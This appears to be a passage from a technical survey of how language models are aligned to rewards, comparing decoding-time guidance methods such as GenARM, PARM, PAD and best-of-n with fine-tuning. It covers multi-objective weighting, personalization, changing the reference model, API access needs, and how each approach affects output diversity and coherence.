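To balance several objectives, Xu and colleagues train one guide for each, using comparisons labelled for that objective alone. At every token, the decoder raises each guide's probability to a power that the user can set:

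$$\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \prod_i \pi_r^{(i)}(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{\alpha_i/\beta},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the weight of objective $i$. Suppose the language model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each. A helpfulness guide favours the first by 80 to 20, and a harmlessness guide favours the second by 70 to 30. With a beta of 1 and weights of 0.5 each, the first token gets 57%. Weights of 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness reduce it to 40%.

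The weights need some tuning because separately trained guides don't share a scale. With Alpaca-7B, Xu and colleagues varied the helpfulness exponent from 0 to 1 and the harmlessness exponent from 5 to 0. With GPT-4 as judge, GenARM achieved about the same trade-offs as reinforcement learning, which needed a new training run for every set of weights.

Fine-tuning can avoid most of those runs too. A developer trains one model per objective and combines them afterwards. Rewarded Soups, a method from 2023, averages the models' weights, so generation costs no more than with a single model. MOD, from 2024, runs all the models and averages their log-probabilities instead. The formula for the target distribution supports MOD's approach. If model $i$ has reached its target, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r_i/\beta)$ up to rescaling, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to one, then

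$$\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{\alpha_i} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \alpha_i r_i(y)\right).$$

This is exactly the target for the weighted reward over complete responses, but only an approximation when applied one token at a time. Averaging network weights lacks this justification because a network's output does not change in proportion to its weights. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, GenARM achieved better trade-offs than Rewarded Soups.

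A third option is to train one model to follow a stated preference. Rewards-in-Context, for instance, puts the desired scores into the prompt during fine-tuning. Users can then change the balance between objectives by changing the prompt, without using a second network or combining models. The model still needs more training when a developer adds an objective.

### One guide for several objectives

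With three objectives, GenARM runs three guides for every token. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, replace them with a single guide that takes the user's weights as an input. They adapt each weight matrix in the guide with

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_0 + s\,B\,W(\alpha)\,A.$$

$A$ and $B$ are thin matrices, as in LoRA, and $s$ is a scaling constant. Between $A$ and $B$ is a small square matrix $W$, part of which depends on the user's weights. In the experiments that part was 4 × 4, so only 16 numbers per adapted matrix depended on the user's preferences. During training, the program repeatedly draws a random set of weights, computes the corresponding guide, and updates it on comparisons for all the objectives, weighting each objective's loss by its drawn weight.

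Lin and colleagues tested the method over a range of weights. Hypervolume measures the share of the space of possible scores enclosed by a method's best trade-offs. Mean inner product multiplies each user weight by the reward for that objective and sums the results, so it is high when responses do well on what the user asked for. In the second and third tests, MOD used small fine-tuned models to guide the larger one.

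| Test | Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, 7B model | Rewarded Soups | 69.8 | 1.40 |
| | MOD | 90.0 | 2.15 |
| | GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 |
| | PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 |
| The same, 65B model with 7B guides | MOD | 96.6 | 2.94 |
| | GenARM | 114.8 | 1.81 |
| | PARM | 121.7 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, 7B model with 1.1B guides | MOD | 42.9 | 0.92 |
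| | GenARM | 44.4 | 0.93 |
| | PARM | 82.1 | 1.42 |

PARM leads throughout, but the set-up may have disadvantaged GenARM. For the first test, Lin and colleagues trained PARM for two epochs and GenARM's guides for one. They also kept the weights between 0 and 1, with beta set to 1, whereas Xu and colleagues had used harmlessness exponents of up to 5. GenARM's low inner product in the first test may therefore partly reflect a poor choice of scale.

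In the test with three objectives, PARM took 39.0 seconds to generate 512 tokens, 19% less than GenARM's 48.4 seconds. A saving of about a fifth is expected, because PARM runs one 1.1B guide alongside the 7B language model, for a total of 8.1 billion weights, while GenARM runs three guides, for a total of 10.3 billion. Lin and colleagues describe PARM's inference as faster by a factor equal to the number of objectives, but this can only be true of the guides' share of the work.

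When a developer adds an objective, GenARM needs one more guide and can keep the old ones, but PARM has to retrain its shared guide on all the objectives. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) keeps the single guide but makes it depend on text descriptions of the objectives. It turns each description into a vector, mixes the vectors according to the user's weights, and uses the mixture to scale and shift features that all the objectives share. On the safety test, where PARM had been the strongest earlier method, the paper reports gains of 18.5% in hypervolume and 30.2% in mean inner product. When a small guide steered a larger model, the gains were 9.1% and 6.8%.

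A developer who already has separate guides can also combine them in ways other than a weighted sum. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats the objectives as players in a game. For each candidate token, every player offers the language model an incentive between zero and the player's own weighted reward, and the incentive is deducted from that player's payoff. The paper proves that the game has a unique outcome. This outcome maximises the weighted reward minus a KL penalty multiplied by the number of objectives, and minus a further penalty for making any candidate much rarer than before. With two objectives the KL penalty is doubled, so the method steers the model less strongly than a weighted sum does at the same settings. The method still needs a trained guide for each objective, although the paper calls it training-free.

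### A new reward function

Reweighting the existing guides doesn't help if the new reward measures something that none of them has learned. Best-of-n then needs a new scorer. This takes no training if the scorer is a program, such as a check on length or format, or a published reward model. Otherwise the developer has to collect comparisons and train a reward model.

Controlled Decoding also needs a new value function, but the developer can train it on the responses sampled for the old one after scoring them with the new reward, because the responses themselves don't depend on the reward. GenARM needs comparisons labelled for the new preference. An existing reward model can supply the labels, as in UniARM, so people don't have to, but the guide still has to be trained.

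Fine-tuning with LoRA requires a new adapter, and the old ones remain usable. In Hu and colleagues' GPT-3 experiment, one adapter took up 35 megabytes, so adapters for 100 different rewards would need 3.5 gigabytes beside a 350-gigabyte model. A server can keep one copy of the model in memory and use a different adapter for each request. For an input $h$ to a weight matrix, it computes

$$W_0 h + \frac{\alpha}{r} B_j A_j h,$$

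where $j$ is the reward that the user has chosen. The server can compute the first term for a whole batch of users together. The second is different for each adapter but small: at rank 8 in LLaMA 7B, it adds 0.39% to the arithmetic for an attention matrix. Merging the adapter into $W_0$ removes even that, but the merged copy then serves only one reward.

The guides that Lin and colleagues trained for GenARM were LoRA adapters, each with about 1.5 million trained weights in the test with three objectives. A new reward therefore requires one new adapter with either LoRA fine-tuning or guided decoding, which weakens the usual argument for guided decoding. Guided decoding has the advantage when the guide is much smaller than the language model, or when only the provider can train the language model. When the guide is the same size, training a new adapter for the language model takes about as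 much work as training one for the guide, and avoids running the guide afterwards.

### A new user

A new user can often be described by weights on familiar qualities, such as brevity or technical depth. PAD, the method of Chen and colleagues, builds this into its guide. The reward is

$$R(p, s, a) = w_p^{\top} \phi(s, a),$$

where $\phi$ describes the features of choosing token $a$ after text $s$, and $w_p$ records how much a person with preference $p$ wants each feature. Training first fixes $w_p$ and teaches the network the features. It then freezes the network and trains only a small layer that produces $w_p$ from a description of the user. After that, a new description is enough to change the guidance.

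Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare each method's responses with those of the unguided Llama-3-8B model. The table shows the average win rate over helpfulness, harmlessness and humour when each method was used to target all three at once.

| Method | P-Soups prompts | HelpSteer2 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 59% | 51% |
| Rewards-in-Context | 62% | 59% |
| MetaAligner, a model that corrects responses | 71% | 72% |
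| MOD | 74% | 59% |
| Stating the preference in the prompt | 76% | 60% |
| PAD | 78% | 69% |

PAD beat both methods that fine-tune a single final model, Rewarded Soups and Rewards-in-Context, by wide margins. It led stating the preference in the prompt by only 2 points on one dataset and 9 on the other, and prompting needs neither training nor a second network. However, prompting's average score from three reward models on P-Soups was 0.18, compared with 0.32 for the unguided model and 0.85 for PAD. Whether PAD is worth two to three times the generation time therefore depends on the choice of judge.

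PAD also outperformed prompting and MetaAligner on eight preferences that were absent from its training and that combined qualities such as expert, concise and creative. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how badly PAD can do on a new preference, and the bound grows with the distance between the new $w_p$ and the nearest one already learned. The bound guarantees nothing for a user who cares about something the features do not capture.

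Other recent work also assumes that a few shared features explain most differences between people. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) lists several such methods and examines when preference data can reveal the features. The people in the data have to differ in the relevant ways for this to work. If everyone in the training set wanted formal language, the data could not show how to serve someone who doesn't.

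A user may also be unable to describe what they want, so the developer has to ask questions. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) measured how many questions this takes. On one test set, the win rate rose from 52% with no questions to 65% after one, 85% after about five and 96% after about 21. On another, reaching 86% took about 34 questions. Few people would answer 34 questions before using a chatbot, although a service could spread them over many conversations.

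Even a good profile may not suit every request. *EXACT* (2026) reports that in existing human preference datasets, a person's taste in style often differs from prompt to prompt. Its method retrieves the preferences the user expressed on similar past prompts and adds only those to the context. A separate adapter for each user would apply the same average taste to every prompt.

### A different reference model

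Models are often replaced within months, so a developer may keep the reward and change the language model. Fine-tuning then has to be repeated. A LoRA adapter fits only matrices of the same size, and even if the new model's matrices match, the adapter was trained to adjust different weights. The reward model for best-of-n takes text as input, so it works with any language model, but its scores may become less reliable if the new model's responses are unlike those in the reward model's training data.

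GenARM also requires its single-token guide to share a vocabulary with the language model, because it multiplies the two models' probabilities for the same token. If one model treats "unhelpful" as a single token and the other splits it into "un" and "helpful", there is no pair of probabilities to multiply. Models in the same family often share a vocabulary, as the 7B and 70B versions of Tulu 2 do, but models from different developers usually don't. The decoder can work around a mismatch by turning each candidate back into text and splitting it into the guide's tokens. The guide then has to score each candidate text separately instead of covering the whole vocabulary in a single call.

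When Chen and colleagues reused their Llama-3-8B guide with four other models, GPT-4 rated the guided responses above the same model's unguided ones in 75% to 85% of comparisons. However, Llama-2-7b-chat's average score from the reward models fell from 0.97 without guidance to 0.96 with it, because its responses became more helpful and harmless but less humorous.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *W2S-AlignTree*, avoid the vocabulary problem by scoring chunks of text. The large model proposes several continuations, and two small models, one aligned and one not, each compute the probability of the text so far. The score is

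$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{small, aligned}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{small, unaligned}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)}.$$

A tree search then focuses more on high-scoring continuations and on points where the large model is uncertain. The score does not depend on the large model, so the same pair can guide any model that produces text.

Guidance from Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version raised the reward of Qwen2.5-7B on a set of user instructions from 0.90 to 1.33, and that of Llama-3-8B from −0.68 to −0.10. But the instruction-tuned 1B model scored 0.64 on its own, so a developer with Llama-3-8B would have obtained a higher reward by using that model and skipping the search.

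### When the reference model outweighs the new reward

Sometimes the output hardly changes even when a developer rebuilds everything correctly. In Wang and colleagues' example of political slant, the reference model gave the slanted answer 90% of the time and the neutral one 10%. With a reward of 1 for the slanted answer, 2 for the neutral one and a beta of 1, the neutral answer's share rose only to 23%, and the user's average reward rose only from 1.10 to 1.23.

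Fine-tuning to the same objective has the same limit, because PPO and DPO approximate the same distribution. A developer can exceed it by lowering beta to one third, which raises the probability of the neutral answer to 69%. Three successive rounds of fine-tuning at a beta of 1 would have the same effect if each round used the previous model as its reference, since each round multiplies the odds of that answer by $e$. Best-of-n does not use beta, and with 11 samples it returns the neutral answer 69% of the time.

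Wang and colleagues' alternative replaces the rewards with 0 and 3. When there are only two answers, this has the same effect as lowering beta to one third, and the user's average reward, measured on the original scale, is 1.69 either way. The two methods differ when the reward model makes a large error, such as giving a third, worthless response a score of 8. With beta at one third, that response's odds against the neutral answer grow by a factor of $e^{18}$, or about 66 million. With rewards limited to 3, both responses get the maximum, so their odds stay the same as in the reference model.

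The threshold between low and high rewards has to suit each prompt. For a maximum reward of $B$, it is the value $m$ at which

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w(y)\,(r(y) - m)\big] = 0,$$

where $w(y)$ is $e^{B/\beta}$ for responses at or above the threshold and 1 for those below. In the example, $0.9(1-m) + 0.1e^3(2-m) = 0$ gives 1.69, the average reward that the user ends up with. Simpler rules did worse in a test with Qwen3-8B and Controlled Decoding. The average reward was 2.95 without guidance, 2.96 when Wang and colleagues merely capped the rewards, 3.18 with the reference model's average as the threshold, and 3.37 with their own rule.

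This remedy adds to the work of changing a reward. The threshold depends on the reward function and on $B/\beta$. In the example, it would move from 1.69 to 1.98 if $\beta$ fell to 0.5. With Controlled Decoding, the developer shapes the rewards before training the guide, so even changing the strength requires new thresholds and a new guide to keep the shaping optimal. ARGS computes the threshold while it generates, and a new reward needs no training. The calculation took about 0.03 seconds for a 128-token response, while the average response took 14 seconds.

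### What access each approach needs

A developer may know which component to rebuild and still lack the access to do it.

| Access to the language model | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Complete responses as text | Best-of-n |
| Text, with the option of continuing a partial response | Blockwise Controlled Decoding, QAlign |
| Probabilities for the next token | ARGS, GenARM, PARM, PAD, CARDS |
| The weights | PPO, DPO, LoRA, Rewarded Soups, and everything above |

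ARGS can still choose among 10 candidates when a commercial service returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, but using it this way can be impractical. The developer's program has to pick each token and send the text back, so a 500-token response takes 500 requests in sequence. Best-of-16 takes 16 requests, which the program can send all at once.

A provider can also train a model on a customer's data without releasing the weights. The customer can then change the reward only in the ways the training service supports. For instance, a service that accepts pairs of preferred and rejected responses allows DPO but not PPO against the customer's own reward model.

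Providers set these terms separately for each model and revise them, so a model's successor may not offer the same access. Before choosing an approach, a developer should check whether the service returns token probabilities and for how many candidate tokens, whether it will continue a partial response, and what kinds of training it offers. Best-of-n depends least on these features. Developers who download an open model don't depend on the provider for any of them and can choose an approach by cost and quality.

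## What each approach does to diversity and coherence

Studies of decoding-time alignment and of fine-tuning both report output diversity, but they often measure different things. When Khanov and colleagues compared ARGS with PPO and DPO, they scored each response by how little it repeated itself. Studies of fine-tuning more often compare several responses to the same prompt. A model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second if each response contains little repetition but the responses closely resemble one another.

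### What the scores measure

Khanov and colleagues' diversity score uses n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. It multiplies the share of distinct n-grams for runs of two, three and four:

$$\text{diversity}(y) = \prod_{n=2}^{4} \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams in } y}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams in } y}.$$

In the text "the lights are bright and the lights are cheap", with each word as one token, six of the eight pairs of consecutive tokens are distinct, as are six of the seven triples and all six runs of four. The score is therefore 0.75 × 0.86 × 1 = 0.64. A text that never repeats a pair of tokens scores 1.

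This score doesn't measure how much responses to the same prompt differ from each other. Greedy ARGS always takes the token with the highest total, so 16 requests with the same prompt produce 16 identical responses, even if the text itself is varied. A response can also score high without being good. In one of Khanov and colleagues' examples, a user asks which materials to look for in a winter glove. The greedy decoding response only asks what the user means by "winter glove", but it scores 1 because it doesn't repeat any pair of words. The ARGS response at least answers the question by recommending leather, but it scores lower because it then adds seven sentences that begin with "They are also".

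*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) sampled 16 responses to each prompt and compared them in four ways.

| Measure | How it works | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic diversity | Represents the meaning of each response as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and averages the cosine distance over all pairs | 0 for identical meanings, near 1 for unrelated ones |
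| Vendi score | Converts the same similarities into an effective number of different responses | 1 to 16 |
| Logical diversity | Uses a classifier to estimate whether one response implies or contradicts another | 0 if they imply each other, 1 if neutral, above 1 if they mostly contradict |
| Lexical diversity | Counts the distinct n-grams in all 16 responses together, with an adjustment for length | 0 to 1 |

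Suppose 15 of the 16 responses are identical and the last is unrelated. Then 15 of the 120 pairs have a distance of 1, which gives a semantic diversity of 0.125 and a Vendi score of 1.26. If the responses instead split into two unrelated groups of eight, the semantic diversity is 0.53 and the Vendi score is 2. But 16 responses that all differ slightly could also have a semantic diversity of 0.125, so that score alone can't distinguish them from 15 identical responses and one outlier.

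Coherence scores rely on embeddings too. Khanov and colleagues take the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the response, which mainly shows whether the two share a topic. A false answer on the right topic can score as well as a true one, and a response that copied the prompt would score 1. In another of their examples, a user has already listed call centre, restaurant and warehouse jobs, and greedy decoding stays on topic but unhelpfully asks what kind of work the user would like. Over the whole test, greedy decoding had slightly higher coherence than ARGS, 0.544 against 0.526, even though GPT-4 tended to prefer ARGS's responses. A gap of a few hundredths is therefore weak evidence about quality.

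### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Researchers noticed early on that alignment could narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Kirk and colleagues. PPO made summaries less varied, both for a single post and from one post to the next, but it did not meaningfully change how varied the outputs were on instruction following.

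Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss through each stage of training. They used Olmo 3, an open model family whose developer released the weights after every stage, and tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters. All of them descend from one base model, which had not yet learned from examples of good answers. The versions belong to three lines:

- Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and then reinforcement learning followed.
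- Instruct started from Think's first stage and learned from 2.2 million further examples, which came from more sources and left out the reasoning. It then went through DPO and reinforcement learning as well.
- RL-Zero applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, in six variants with different kinds of reward.

The test covered 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about values. Karouzos and colleagues removed Think's reasoning and scored only its final answers. The table shows how much of the base model's semantic diversity remained, averaged over the tasks.

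| Line | After example answers | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | 93% |

Think lost 62% of the base model's diversity while learning from example answers, before any training on preferences. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the narrow source of the examples. Instruct's first stage started from this narrowed model and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity, which fits their explanation. But the Instruct data also differed in format and content, and retraining a narrowed model may itself affect diversity. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can restore some of the lost diversity, but not that the number of sources caused the recovery.

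RL-Zero's 93% is less impressive because these models had also improved little on most tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model was right 56% of the time on the first attempt. The RL-Zero variants scored between 50% and 61%, and Think scored 93%. The reinforcement learning in all three lines had no KL penalty (a beta of zero), so the shared objective would allow a model to put all its probability on one top-scoring response. The variety that remained probably means that training stopped far short of that point.

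One RL-Zero variant, which trained for longer on code, had a first-attempt success rate of 66.5% on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, compared with 1.6% for the base model. Its semantic diversity on those problems was slightly higher than the base model's (0.439 against 0.411), but its diversity among correct programs was lower (0.071 against 0.123).

### Better stories that resemble one another

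The measures conflicted most on story writing. From the base model to the final Think model, semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6, while lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Yet in direct comparisons, the judge model GPT-4.1 mini preferred Think's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero's stories were about as varied as the base model's but won only about half of their comparisons.

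Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the aligned models use varied wording for much the same content. Part of the lexical result may instead come from less repetition within each story. Their lexical score pools all 16 stories, so it also rises when each story repeats itself less, and base models often get stuck in repetition at low sampling temperatures. The score could therefore rise even as the stories grew more alike.

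Logical diversity fell only from 1.16 to 1.12, which means the classifier still detected more contradiction than agreement between the stories. The judge compared one story with another, so it could not penalise a model for writing similar stories every time. The training benefits someone who asks for a single story but may not benefit a teacher who asks for 30 different ones.

Losing variety can also be desirable when the lost responses were wrong. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety among all responses and among only the correct ones. On IFEval, which tests instructions with checkable requirements such as length, 83% of the drop remained when they counted only correct responses. The figure was 57% to 64% in mathematics. On two sets of Python problems, it was 38% for MBPP and below 10% for HumanEval, where most of the lost variety consisted of programs that didn't work.

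In two comparisons of fine-tuned models, the model with less varied correct responses also gained less from repeated sampling. On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of problems at the first attempt and 95.7% within 16 attempts. Instruct started lower, at 81.2%, but reached 98.2%, and its correct programs differed more in structure. The pattern was similar for majority voting. On algebra problems, RL-Zero trained on mathematics and Think with its reasoning switched off were both right about 49% of the time. RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting over 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for Think.

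Decoding-time methods don't avoid all of this loss, because their reference model has usually learned from example answers too. A decoder that used Instruct's first stage as its reference would start with 62% of the base model's diversity, and leaving out DPO and reinforcement learning could avoid the later fall to 34%. With Think's first stage as its reference, it would start at 38%, the same level as the fully trained Think model.

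### Whether decoding can restore the variety

Karouzos and colleagues claim that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". Their main test was to insert an empty reasoning section so that Think answered without reasoning first. In mathematics, code and most open-ended tasks, this did not restore variety. They write that it did not do so on any task, but their results for summaries contradict this.

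| Dataset | Diversity of base model | Diversity of Think | Diversity of Think without reasoning | Think's win rate | Win rate without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38.2% | 12.5% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 97.8% | 49.6% |
| XSum | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96.0% | 73.9% |

The win rates are against the summaries supplied with each dataset. On TL;DR, Think regained 84% of the lost diversity, but its summaries became worse than the base model's, which won 26.0% of the time. Much of that variety may therefore come from summaries that are bad in different ways. On XSum, this change at decoding time regained only 21% of the lost diversity but kept a large part of the gain in quality, winning 73.9% of comparisons, compared with 26.7% for the base model.

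They also varied the sampling settings, but only for the base model. At the temperature of 0.6 used throughout the study, its semantic diversity was on average 11% lower than at its recommended settings, which include a temperature of 1.0. This difference is too small for the choice of temperature to have caused the large gaps between models. They did not test a higher temperature on Think or Instruct, and they did not try guided decoding or best-of-n. Their claim holds on most tasks for the one intervention they tested, but it is too broad for decoding in general.

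Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this more directly in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts at increasing temperatures. Higher temperatures made the responses more varied, but quality fell quickly above 1. When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative, the DPO model repeatedly wrote about a Dr. Amelia and her father. At a temperature of 1.4, the characters varied more, but one story broke down into fragments of computer code.

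A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose 10,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of one in 10 million at every position, for a combined probability of 0.1%. A 100-token response then has a 90% chance of containing none of them. A temperature of 1.4 raises each token's probability to the power of 1/1.4 and rescales the results, which increases the unsuitable tokens' combined probability to 9.1%. The chance that the response contains none of them falls to about 0.007%.

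Discarding improbable tokens before sampling reduces this problem. Slocum and colleagues tested three rules for doing so: top-k, which keeps a fixed number of tokens; top-p, which keeps the most probable tokens up to a fixed total probability; and min-p, which drops tokens far less probable than the most probable one. These rules can improve the trade-off between quality and diversity at high temperatures. Decoding can therefore recover some of the variety that DPO removes, but with some loss of quality.

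### Changing the objective

Slocum and colleagues trace the loss of variety to the KL penalty, which combines two quantities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - H(\pi).$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is high when the model spreads its probability over many responses. The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is high when the model gives high probability to responses that are improbable under the reference model. In the ordinary objective, beta multiplies both, so lowering beta to give the reward more weight also weakens the incentive for variety.

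The effect is severe when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one of two answers and the reference model gives them equally often, a beta of 0.1 turns people's 4 to 1 preference into odds of $4^{10}$ to 1, so the aligned model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues rely on the same exponential to argue that the objective itself produces narrow output.

The remedy, Soft Preference Learning or SPL, gives entropy its own weight, alpha:

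$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

When alpha equals beta, this is the usual objective. In general, the best distribution is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\alpha}\right) \propto \pi^*(y)^{\beta/\alpha},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the ordinary target. The ratio of alpha to beta acts as a temperature on whole responses. A ratio of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales, so the 88/12 split from the first section becomes 73/27. With an alpha of 1 and an even-handed reference model, SPL would reproduce the 80/20 division of opinion exactly.

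DeRa can also produce the 73/27 split, by moving the model halfway back to its reference. The two methods differ when the reference model's outputs already lack variety. If the reference gives one answer 100 times as often as another and the two earn equal rewards, DeRa leaves the odds at 100 to 1 at every setting, whereas SPL with a ratio of 2 reduces them to 10 to 1. SPL could therefore restore variety lost before preference training, but a developer has to choose the ratio before training.

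In practice, Slocum and colleagues train SPL with a variant of DPO's loss, which needs no reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPL}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

SPL gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than raising DPO's temperature in all nine comparisons, which paired each of three diversity measures with each of three quality measures. In six of the nine, it also gave a better trade-off than every sampling rule. Most of SPL's responses remained intelligible even at very high ratios.

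They credit this to applying the temperature to whole responses instead of single tokens, but that cannot be the full explanation. If each token's probabilities did not depend on the earlier tokens, the two kinds of temperature would be exactly the same, and SPL's ideal distribution would contain as much nonsense as ordinary sampling at that temperature. A likelier reason for much of the difference is that the loss compares only pairs of responses from the training data, which are mostly fluent. Training should therefore do little to make unsuitable tokens more probable, while a higher sampling temperature makes all of them more probable.

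More variety helped on the hardest GSM8K problems, where SPL's accuracy with 128 attempts was 10% higher than DPO's and 4% higher than that of DPO with a raised temperature. It hurt on easy and medium problems, where ordinary DPO did best. A model that matched the division of opinion among raters exactly would also reproduce their mistakes. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dialogue dataset, and researchers think much of this was random error.

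Karouzos and colleagues mention another possible remedy, which is to reverse the KL divergence so that it averages over the reference model's responses instead of the new model's. In principle, this penalises the new model more for dropping responses that the reference gives. But GX-Chen and colleagues show that common rewards and settings can make the optimal distribution narrow with either direction of the divergence, so reversing it does not guarantee variety.

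### Fine-tuning towards a chosen level of diversity

Fine-tuning can also be the means of restoring variety, if the training data have it. Skobelev and colleagues measure diversity by collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt match. For answers with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, it is

$$C = \sum_i p_i^2.$$

Collision probability is the chance that two independently drawn answers match. It is 0.5 for a 50/50 split and 0.82 for a 90/10 split. Dividing the model's collision probability by that of the people it should imitate gives a ratio. If the ratio is above 1, the model's answers are too alike, and if it is below 1, they are too varied.

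They fine-tuned four small Gemma and Qwen models with LoRA on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt gave a demographic group and a question, and the model chose one of the listed answers. Before training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After about 3,000 training examples, all 12 combinations of model and survey stayed within 10% of the human level. Training on too little data could move a model further from that level. One model started close to it, but early training raised its ratio to 2.22 on an American survey before it recovered.

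In a second experiment, the models wrote Python programs, and the score was based on similarities in program structure rather than exact matches. Two models initially produced less varied programs than human programmers did, and two produced more varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four closer to the human level.

Part of the early narrowing comes from random error. Suppose people split 50/50 on a question. If one training run learns 60/40 and another 40/60, their average is correct, but each has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50, so its answers vary too little. A model that starts with very even probabilities also has the opposite error, which can be larger. Both errors shrink with more data. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the model's collision probability differs from the human one by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution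 to the model. For a divergence of 0.01 nats, the difference is at most 0.1.

This result is compatible with the collapse in Olmo 3. Training on example answers brings the model's variety closer to that of the examples, and two teacher models supply much less variety than thousands of people do. Preference training instead moves the model towards the reference distribution tilted by the reward, and more data will bring it closer to that target even when the target is narrow.

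### Variety under guided decoding

Khanov and colleagues compared ARGS with other decoding methods on the same LLaMA-7B model, which had already been trained on preferred responses. ARGS used 10 candidates and a reward weight of 1.5.

| Decoding method | Average reward | Diversity within a response | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5.73 | 0.619 | 0.544 |
| ARGS, greedy | 6.87 | 0.670 | 0.526 |
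| Top-k sampling | 5.48 | 0.783 | 0.551 |
| ARGS, sampling | 6.56 | 0.772 | 0.525 |
| Top-p sampling | 5.12 | 0.813 | 0.542 |

The fairest comparisons are between the two greedy methods and between ARGS with sampling and top-k sampling. Adding reward guidance slightly reduced repetition with greedy selection. With sampling, it made almost no difference to repetition and raised the average reward by about a fifth. Switching ARGS from greedy selection to sampling increased diversity from 0.670 to 0.772 and lowered the average reward by 0.31 points. Guidance at this strength therefore did little harm to diversity within a response, and sampling affected diversity more than guidance did.

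Coherence stayed close to that of greedy decoding at reward weights of 0.5 and 1 but declined when the weight became too large. The scoring rule makes this expected, since a large enough weighted reward can outweigh the higher probability that the language model assigns to a token that fits the context.

None of these scores measures how much ARGS's responses to the same prompt differ from one another. With greedy selection, the responses are identical. With sampling they can differ, but the reward can narrow or widen the choice at each token, depending on how far apart the candidates' rewards are.

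### How much variety selection removes

Best-of-n can remove nearly all variety between responses, even though it samples from a frozen model. In the first section's example, the reference model gives answers A and B equally often, and A always scores slightly higher. Best-of-4 changes the split from 50/50 to 94/6, so two users who asked the same question would get the same answer 88% of the time instead of 50%.

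The loss is much smaller when the scores of the two kinds of answer overlap. Suppose A and B are now two kinds of story whose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and A's average is 0.2 higher. A good story of kind B then often scores higher than an ordinary one of kind A.

| Method | Share of kind A |
|---|---|
| One sample | 50% |
| Best-of-4 | 55% |
| Best-of-16 | 59% |
| Best-of-64 | 62% |

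Best-of-n thus preserves variation that has little effect on the reward and removes variation that consistently raises or lowers it. If the reward model always scored one tone or political view higher, selection would make the output uniform in that respect, even if people were almost evenly divided about it.

In the same example, a fine-tuned model that reached the target of the shared objective with a beta of 0.57 would have the same average reward as best-of-16, and would also write stories of kind A 59% of the time. In this idealised case, the two approaches lose the same amount of variety between the kinds for the same gain in reward. Any difference in practice would have to come from how each approach falls short of its ideal, from the fine-tuning data, or from optimising one approach more strongly for reward.

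A practical advantage of decoding is that a developer can choose the alignment strength for each request. A service could use best-of-16 for code, where most of the variety it removes may be errors, and a single sample for a list of story ideas. A fine-tuned model has one distribution for all requests, although sampling temperature and DeRa provide some control.

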